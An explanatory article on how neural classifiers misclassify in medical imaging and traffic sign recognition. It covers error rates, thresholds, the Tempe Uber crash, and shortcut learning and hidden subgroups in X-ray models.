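# Misdiagnosis and misread traffic signs: how neural classifiers fail in medicine and in self-driving cars

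## How a neural classifier labels an image and how its errors are counted

A neural classifier is a computer program, trained on examples, that assigns one of a set of labels to an input such as an image. Hospitals use them to look for disease in mammograms, CT scans, photographs of the retina and slides of tissue. Cars use them to read speed limits and other road signs through a camera behind the windscreen. In both settings some labels are wrong, and each wrong label is a misclassification whether or not anyone is harmed. A radiologist may spot a tumour the software missed, and a driver may brake for a stop sign the car did not register. Sometimes nobody catches the error, and the patient goes untreated or the car enters the junction without stopping.

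Evidence about these failures comes in several kinds that are easily confused. A laboratory demonstration shows that a failure can happen, and a measured error rate shows how often it happens under stated conditions. An incident report records that something went wrong, often without a known cause, though an investigation may later find the cause of that one incident. To judge any of this evidence, a reader needs to know what the software computes and what counts as an error.

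### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 48 pixels wide and 48 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 6,912 in all. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes a network that sorts pictures of this size into 43 types of German traffic sign. The network is small and old, but it shows the steps in labelling an image clearly.

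The first layer slides 100 small filters, each seven pixels square, across the picture. Each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the results, which gives a large number wherever the picture matches a certain pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block, which shrinks the grid of results and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in the sign's position. Two more rounds of filtering and shrinking follow, with 150 and then 250 filters that respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. Two final layers combine the resulting 2,250 numbers into 43 scores, one for each type of sign.

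The network's weights start out random. During training, the computer runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the scores with the right answers and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. Cireşan and colleagues also shifted, rotated and rescaled the training pictures at random, so that the network would correctly classify signs that were off-centre or tilted. Training tunes the weights to whatever features separated the labels in the training pictures, which may not be the features a person would use.

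Raw scores can be any size, so a last step, the softmax function, turns them into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the scores for "50", "80" and "stop" are 4, 2 and 1, the shares are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is the class with the largest share, here "50".

The shares may not behave like probabilities, even though they look like them. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) point out in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* that a high score does not always mean a correct label. For example, a network could output 95% on each of a hundred pictures and be right about eighty of them. Because the shares must add up to one across the labels on the list, a picture that belongs to none of the classes, such as an advertisement or an unfamiliar foreign sign,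 still gets one of those labels unless the designers have added an "unknown" class or a minimum score.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A minimum score of this kind is called a threshold. Cireşan and colleagues tested the effect of thresholds on a committee of 25 networks, whose outputs they averaged. Without a threshold, the committee mislabelled 0.54% of the test pictures. When they set aside every picture whose top score was below 0.51, they lost 1% of the pictures and the error rate fell to 0.24%. A threshold of 0.94 left only one wrong label, but it also left 6.67% of the pictures, more than 800, without a label. On a road, each of those would be a sign that the car failed to report.

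Medical software often has the simpler task of deciding whether a scan contains a suspicious finding. It reports a finding when the scan's score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. If the scores of sick and healthy people overlap, no threshold eliminates both missed disease and false alarms.

A false negative is a case that the system should have flagged but did not, such as a missed tumour or an unseen stop sign. A false positive is a case that it flagged by mistake, as when a healthy woman is recalled for more tests or a car brakes with no obstacle ahead. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. US regulators give all three as examples of suitable accuracy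 measures in their rule on *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, which covers programs that help doctors judge whether a lesion looks malignant.

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. It flags 48 of the 60 women with cancer (80%) and misses 12. It also flags about 398 of the 9,940 women without cancer (4%).

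| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 398 | 446 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,542 | 9,554 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 446 women with a flag, 48 have cancer, a positive predictive value of just under 11%. The value is this low because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 166 to one, so even software that correctly clears 96% of healthy women produces many more false flags than true ones. If the same software examined 10,000 women of whom 600 had cancer, it would flag 480 women with cancer and 376 healthy women, and more than half of its flags would be right.

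Because cancer is rare, the results for women without a flag make the software look better than it is. Of these women, 99.9% have no cancer, although the software missed one cancer in five. A program that never flagged anyone would score 99.4% on this measure. Its overall accuracy would also be 99.4%, compared with 95.9% for the real software, even though it would find no cancers. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, notes that in published results, too, high figures for negative findings depend on how common the disease is and can occur alongside poor sensitivity for subtle abnormalities. It advises against ruling out disease on the software's negative result alone.

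With 43 types of sign, the count changes slightly because each wrong label is two errors. If the software labels a 20 speed limit sign as a 70, it has missed a 20 and reported a 70 that is not there. Gao and colleagues found that one of their networks often made this mistake and often confused a school crossing sign with a cycle crossing sign. Both mistakes add the same amount to a plain error rate, although the first could send a car through a slow zone at a dangerous speed, while the second still leaves the driver with a warning.

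### Why a count needs a denominator

To turn a count of failures into a rate, we need to divide it by a denominator, such as the number of scans read, cancers present, signs passed or miles driven. Missing 12 cancers is a bad result if 60 were present, but an excellent one if there were 6,000. Incident reports usually don't include a denominator, so the number of reports alone can't establish whether a product fails often or seldom.

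There are good estimates of how many miles people drive, so their crashes can be expressed as a rate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, puts US road deaths in 2013 at 32,719 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rate for reported crashes was 190 per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and was involved in 11 crashes, or about 850 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate for reported crashes. However, only four of the 11 were serious enough to require an official report. Counting only those four gives a rate of about 310, and with so few crashes, luck could explain the remaining gap. A fair comparison therefore requires counting crashes as carefully as miles, and using the same definition of a crash for human and autonomous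 driving.

If a series of n trials produces no failures, the upper 95% limit on the chance of failure is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented this rule, which they credit to the statistician Hanley, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who were reporting operations without a single death or complication.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

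In the screening example, software that missed none of the 60 cancers could still have a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Here n is 60 rather than 10,000 because the software can miss a cancer only in a woman who has one. Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that such cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

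The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of later use, so a thousand correct readings of signs in daylight don't bound the error rate at night.

### Where the classifier sits in a product

A hospital can use the same network for different jobs. One is triage, in which the software reorders the queue of scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines triage software in its *Product Classification* database as a device that picks out urgent scans for a clinician to review and reports no other findings from the image. A doctor still reads every scan, but a false negative may delay the reading of an urgent one.

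Software used as a second reader works alongside the doctor. In *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for routine gastric biopsy*, pathologists classified each stomach sample on their own, then immediately classified it again with the software's result in view. The difference between the two classifications is the software's effect, whether good or bad. According to the review *Pulmonary nodules*, programs that mark possible nodules on lung scans similarly draw the radiologist's attention to a spot without diagnosing it.

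An autonomous reader delivers a result that no clinician checks against the image. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes IDx-DR, the first such reader the agency authorised, in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. If the photographs are good enough, it recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months. Breast screening may also be moving towards autonomous reading. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that a European certification of September 2026 lets Vara's software issue reports on normal screening exams in 32 countries without a radiologist's review.

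The software's own sensitivity directly reflects the patient's risk of a missed diagnosis only when the software works without a doctor. When a doctor also reads the image, the risk depends on the sensitivity of doctor and software together, which can be higher or lower than either figure alone would suggest.

The older arrangement in cars is a separate sign-reading function. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes one such system. A detector scans the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. A tracker follows the box from frame to frame so that the system treats successive views as one sign. A classifier labels the contents of the box, and a final step takes a vote over the last five labels. The output can go to the dashboard or to intelligent speed assistance, which shows the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car if it exceeds the limit.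 EU law requires intelligent speed assistance in new cars. Each stage can fail in its own way. If the detector misses a sign, the classifier has no image to label, and a test of the classifier alone would not record an error.

Some newer driving systems use a single network, trained end to end, to turn camera images into steering and braking commands or a planned path. Such a network may never produce the label "stop sign". When the car runs a stop sign, investigators may therefore have no label to inspect, and they cannot readily tell whether the network failed to detect the sign or detected it but gave it too little weight. They then have to count errors from the car's behaviour, such as the number of stop signs it runs per thousand it passes.

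How much a classifier's errors matter on the road depends on who is driving. The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise at all times. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set areas or conditions, as a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat does. The levels describe how person and machine divide the work, not how accurate the networks are.

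### The German traffic sign benchmark

Reading traffic signs was one of the first practical tasks on which neural networks beat people. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a competition that ended in 2011. Cireşan and colleagues' committee of networks labelled 99.46% of the test pictures correctly. Thirty-two people, who each labelled about 400 pictures, averaged 98.84%. The organisers then picked the best of eight further candidates to label all 12,630 test pictures, and that person scored 99.22%. A later network reached 99.71%, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*.

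The people and the networks made different errors. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly in pictures too small to make out the digits. The committee did better on those. It had trouble with reflections, graffiti and, above all, the priority road sign, a yellow diamond that was so overexposed in about half of its pictures that the yellow had washed out. That sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors. People rarely misread it because no other sign has that shape.

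The result was valid for classification, but it could not settle how a car would do on the road because of how the organisers made the pictures. They began with about ten hours of video from German roads in daytime. They cut out each sign by hand, so the networks never had to find a sign in a street scene or reject something that only resembled one. (A follow-up benchmark by Houben (2013) tested whether systems could find signs in full camera images.) They dropped signs that appeared in fewer than 30 frames, which removed brief glimpses, and types of sign with fewer than nine examples, which removed rare ones. This reduced the original 70 types to 43. At 30 pictures per sign, the 12,630 test pictures also showed only about 420 physical signs, and pictures of the same sign are far from independent trials.

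Mishra and colleagues measured part of this gap. They took three recent sign-reading systems that had scored between 90% and 94% on still pictures of Indian roads at night and ran them on video, most of it from the same recordings as the stills. The set of stills left out frames with severe glare or blur, but the video test kept every frame. The scores, which count both missed signs and false detections as errors, dropped to between 60% and 70%. These were research systems tested under hard conditions, so the figures don't show how well cars on sale read signs, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

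A drop in accuracy per frame overstates the drop per sign, because a car captures many frames of each sign it passes. In Mishra and colleagues' system, tracking the sign and voting over several frames raised accuracy from about 65% to 75%. But once the system settles on a wrong label, it keeps that label until several frames produce a different one with clearly higher scores, and by then the car may have passed the sign.

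## How a wrong label leads to injury

Suppose a car drives through a stop sign without slowing. People may blame "misclassification", but they use that word for at least five different failures:

- The classifier gave the sign a wrong label, such as "give way".
- The detector never picked out the sign.
- The classifier labelled the sign correctly, but the planning software then made a wrong decision, for example by treating the sign as one for a side road.
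- The car displayed a correct warning and the human driver ignored it.
- The sign was so faded or so twisted on its post that people would also disagree about how to read it.

A more accurate classifier would prevent the wrong label but not a missed detection, a bad plan or a driver's carelessness, and it might not help much with an unreadable sign.

Hospitals have the same mixture of failures. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial programs on CT scans of 176 patients with suspected stroke. The programs look for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the main arteries supplying the brain. Two neuroradiologists agreed that 53 patients had one, but in four of them the blockage was old and the patient was not having an acute stroke. A program that flags such a scan has labelled it correctly but may still call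 out a stroke team unnecessarily. In another patient, both programs mislabelled a narrowed artery as blocked.

### Error, hazard and harm

An error is a label that differs from the truth. A hazard is a situation in which someone will get hurt unless something prevents it, and harm is the injury itself. If a car misses a stop sign at an empty junction, there is an error but no hazard. If a lorry is crossing, there is a hazard, which becomes harm only if neither driver brakes or swerves in time.

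Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car misses one stop sign in 1,000, crossing traffic is present on one approach in 20, and the driver fails to step in one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one collision per 200,000 stop signs. The multiplication is valid only if the three events are independent. Low sun can blind the camera and the driver at the same time, which makes the true collision rate higher.

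Engineers often rank faults using failure modes and effects analysis, which scores each fault on its probability, its severity and the chance that someone detects it before it does damage. Gao and colleagues applied this method to traffic signs but multiplied only probability and severity, dropping the detection score because a sign reader works in real time. That seems right for a car with an empty driver's seat, but when there is an attentive driver, it leaves out the person most likely to prevent an injury.

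### What each error costs

Misreading a 20 speed limit as a 70 is far more dangerous than confusing two warning signs. In a hospital, a missed stroke can leave a patient disabled, while a false alarm may take a radiologist a few minutes to recheck. A threshold set as if both errors were equally bad will therefore be wrong for most purposes.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out how to choose a better one. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct labels cost nothing. If the software flags the scan, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

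(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the software should flag any scan whose probability of disease is above 1/51, or about 2%. Among 51 patients who each have a 1/51 probability of disease, one is ill on average. Flagging all of them produces 50 false alarms, and flagging none produces one miss, which does the same harm. The software should therefore flag a scan that is 97% likely to be healthy. Elkan makes the general point that the best action may be the one that suits a less likely label.

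The same reasoning applies to road signs. Suppose a network gives a speed-limit sign a 60% chance of reading 70 and a 40% chance of reading 20, and that driving at 70 in a 20 zone is 50 times as harmful as driving at 20 in a 70 zone. If we count the lesser harm as 1, acting on the more likely label, 70, has an expected harm of 0.4 × 50 = 20, while acting on 20 has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

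Agreeing on how harmful each error is is much harder than doing the arithmetic. One approach is to work out the relative harms from the threshold a person would choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. For breast samples, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds between 5% and 30% for sending a case to an expert or for further tests. At 5%, a missed malignancy counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times.

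These differences can change which threshold is better. One of the two stroke programs that Ha and colleagues tested is a neural network. At its standard threshold of 0.5, it missed 9 of the 53 blockages and raised 5 false alarms among the other 123 patients. At a threshold of 0.07, it would have missed about 5 and raised about 25 false alarms. If a miss is as harmful as 50 false alarms, the lower threshold reduces the total harm, measured in false alarms, from 455 to 275. If a miss is only as harmful as four, the total rises slightly, from 41 to 45.

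The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a network's output may not be one. Suppose engineers trained a program on equal numbers of scans with and without strokes, and an output of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, is accurate for that mixture. In a hospital where 1% of scans show a stroke, the odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 891, which is a probability of about 0.1%. A scan that seemed well above the 2% threshold is far below it. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, which assumes that only the frequency of the disease has changed and that the scans of sick and healthy people look the same as before.

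### A stop sign at 20 metres per second

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop, needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If its camera can read a stop sign from 80 metres away, the car can travel another 30 metres before it has to start braking. That takes 1.5 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 45 pictures of the sign.

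Suppose the software misses a stop sign in half of all frames. If the misses were independent, like coin tosses, the chance of missing the sign in all 45 frames would be 0.5^45, or about one in 35 trillion, so cars would almost never run a stop sign for this reason.

In practice, successive frames fail together, because low sun, a branch, dirt on the lens or an unfamiliar sign design affects them all in much the same way. Suppose software reads every frame correctly on 999 approaches out of 1,000, but on the other one something hides the sign throughout. Its error rate per frame is 0.1%, 500 times lower than the coin-tossing software's. It still misses one stop sign in a thousand, and a faster camera wouldn't help because the sign would be hidden in the extra frames too.

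The margin also shrinks quickly as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 25 metres per second the car needs 78 metres to stop, which leaves time for about two frames. After a late reading, a car can sometimes still stop in time by braking harder. At 9 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, it can stop from 20 metres per second in about 22 metres, though the car behind may run into it.

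Adding a second classifier helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. The two stroke programs each missed 9 of the 53 blockages. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 1.5 missed patients, but they shared six. They did so even though one program is the neural network and the other uses fixed rules to compare the density of blood vessels on the two sides of the brain. All six patients had blockages in smaller branches of the middle cerebral artery. In most of them, other vessels carried blood around the blockage, so the scan looked nearly normal. Ha and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may lie more in the scans than in either algorithm.

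### A missed stroke in the queue

Hospitals often use stroke software to triage scans, so when it misses a stroke, that scan waits behind the ones it flagged. Brain cells die quickly while the artery is blocked, so the delay causes further brain damage.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA (2025) modelled queues of this kind in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. In one scenario, a single radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 30 minutes per scan. The software has a sensitivity of 92.4% and a specificity of 91.4%, the averages for 12 products the agency has cleared for this type of stroke. With the mix of patients in the model, it flags about 6% of all scans, which take up 4.6% of the radiologist's time.

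If the radiologist always finishes the scan in hand, a new arrival waits an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24 minutes for that scan alone, counting the times when there is none. The queue adds the rest:

| Scan | Calculation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Any scan, no software in use | 24 / (1 − 0.8) | 120 minutes |
| Flagged by the software | 24 / (1 − 0.046) | 25 minutes |
| Not flagged | 24 / ((1 − 0.046) × (1 − 0.8)) | 126 minutes |

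When the software misses a stroke, the patient waits about 100 minutes longer for treatment than a patient whose stroke it flags, but only about 6 minutes longer than if the hospital had no software. Whether the software "delayed treatment" therefore depends on the comparison, and I expect a lawyer and a regulator would choose different ones.

False alarms also move other urgent patients back. In the model, patients with bleeding around the brain, which this software isn't designed to detect, wait up to 15 minutes longer on average at the setting best for stroke patients. If the hospital lowers the threshold much further, their extra wait grows to about 50 minutes. All these effects shrink in a quieter department. When the radiologist is busy only half the time, the same formulas give a difference of about 15 minutes between the waits for flagged and unflagged scans. This fits an earlier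 FDA analysis, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), which found that triage software matters most where staff are few and busy. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a safeguard against misses that moves any scan to the front once it has waited longer than a set maximum.

The harm from a missed clot also depends on who else looks at the scan. In a stroke centre, a neurologist who has just examined a patient with a limp arm may open the scan at once, whatever the software reported. A small hospital may rely on the alert to start a transfer to a centre that can remove the clot, so the same miss could delay treatment far longer. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* describes a randomised trial in which hospitals using the alerts had shorter treatment delays.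 *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* points out that most studies measure times rather than recovery, so how much patients benefit is less clear.

### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the whole chain from wrong label to fatal injury in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was driving itself along a mapped route, while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., on a dry road with street lighting, the car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

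The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
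| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the labels to predict movement. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Each new label therefore erased the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software predicted that she would continue along the next lane when a label lasted long enough for it to build a new history.

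At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be directly in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

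After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding 7 m/s², not merely to soften the impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, so stopping in time required roughly 8.4 m/s². That was over Uber's limit but under the 9 m/s² that police found the car could achieve on that road. This rough calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

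The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where the phone was. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked video from the camera facing the driver's seat.

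### How much the labels explain

The changing labels largely explain why the car made no plan to stop for more than four seconds after detecting her. But they had this effect only because the software discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. Software that kept those positions could have registered an object crossing the road without identifying it. Uber later changed its software to keep them.

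A correct label might not have been enough. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured speed, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, so a single correct label among the wrong ones would have changed little. The label "bicycle" was not clearly wrong for a woman pushing one, and the more serious mistake was to predict that the bicycle would follow the lane.

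Uber reran the sensor data through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found that the new version would have labelled the victim a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software had better labels, kept the tracking history, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking, so we can't tell from the simulation which of these changes would have saved her.

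Other safeguards could have worked despite the wrong labels. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, also found that a standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

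The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes. The labels appear in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limits. On this evidence, the wrong labels contributed to the death in Tempe, but would not have been fatal without a distracted operator and several design choices.

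## Why diagnostic classifiers fail in new hospitals and on some patients

Diagnostic classifiers, like Uber's software in Tempe, do badly on cases that nobody prepared them for. Developers can easily miss the problem because their test images usually come from the same hospitals as their training images.

Many of these failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. Another cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a mark that one hospital's technicians put on their X-rays. Shortcuts often cause errors after a shift, when the feature no longer correlates with the disease. Classifiers can also fail on hidden subgroups, which are patients who share a label with others but look different on the scan and whom nobody has counted separately. These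 failures can occur even at the hospital that supplied the training data.

Most studies of these failures report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan from a patient with the disease than to one from a patient without it. Perfect software has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

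### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first test of whether a neural network that reads X-rays works in hospitals outside its training data. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a type of network that was standard at the time on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

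The AUC of 0.931 was misleading. On Mount Sinai patients alone it was 0.805, and on NIH patients alone it was 0.733. The combined AUC could be higher than both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and simply scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If we pair each pneumonia image with each image without that label, the program ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of the pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital, and it gets half of those right by chance. The total is about 86%, which matches the AUC of 0.861 that Zech and colleagues calculated.

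A network can exploit this only if it can identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided the images into 49 regions, most regions were enough on their own to identify an image as coming from the NIH.

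The problem remains even when a classifier is trained and tested at one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored one maker's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of scanner was correlated with the diagnosis.

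The best evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied only how common pneumonia was. When pneumonia was equally common among both hospitals' training patients, the AUC was 0.739 at the home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the researchers chose patients so that 9.9% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at home and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on one hospital alone did about as well in Indiana as at home, so performance does not always drop at a new hospital.

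Later studies found similar drops elsewhere. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review of skin imaging, describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set meant to resemble clinical practice. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024) that a network for detecting COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on its original patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

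### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a similar network on the same kind of data. The 408 images with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 without it came from the NIH hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with lungs. The network did very well on held-back images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

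The researchers mapped which parts of each image most affected the network's score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, or the image's edges. The researchers then swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the image without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the image with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

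Simpler networks lost as much performance at new hospitals. A network trained on images from a single Spanish region did too, although the researchers had expected those images to contain fewer shortcuts. Some patients with a positive test have normal-looking lungs, so the researchers also checked whether the Spanish labels caused the drop. The drop remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

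External validation, which means testing software on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, exposed this network, but it does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If staff at both the training hospital and the new one tend to X-ray the sickest patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front, software that relies on the beam's direction will pass the external test without learning much about the disease.

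Better data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in both sharpness and contrast that could reveal the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts. One of the three supplied the COVID-19 images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish set, where shoulder position differed between sick and healthy patients.

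### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space around the lung. It can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays to detect 14 conditions. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist looking through its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had not been treated with a chest drain, then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without, which means the network scored an untreated collapsed lung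 below a scan with no collapsed lung almost a quarter of the time.

An example with invented numbers shows how the average hides this. Suppose a test set has 100 collapsed lungs, 80 with drains and 20 without, and the software flags 95% of those with drains but only half of those without. It finds 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100, so its overall sensitivity is 86%. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, its sensitivity would be 50%.

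A classifier can also do badly on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut such as the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13% of the fractures but about 7 of the 12 that the network missed. The researchers suggest that classifiers are particularly likely to do badly on rare and subtle forms of a condition.

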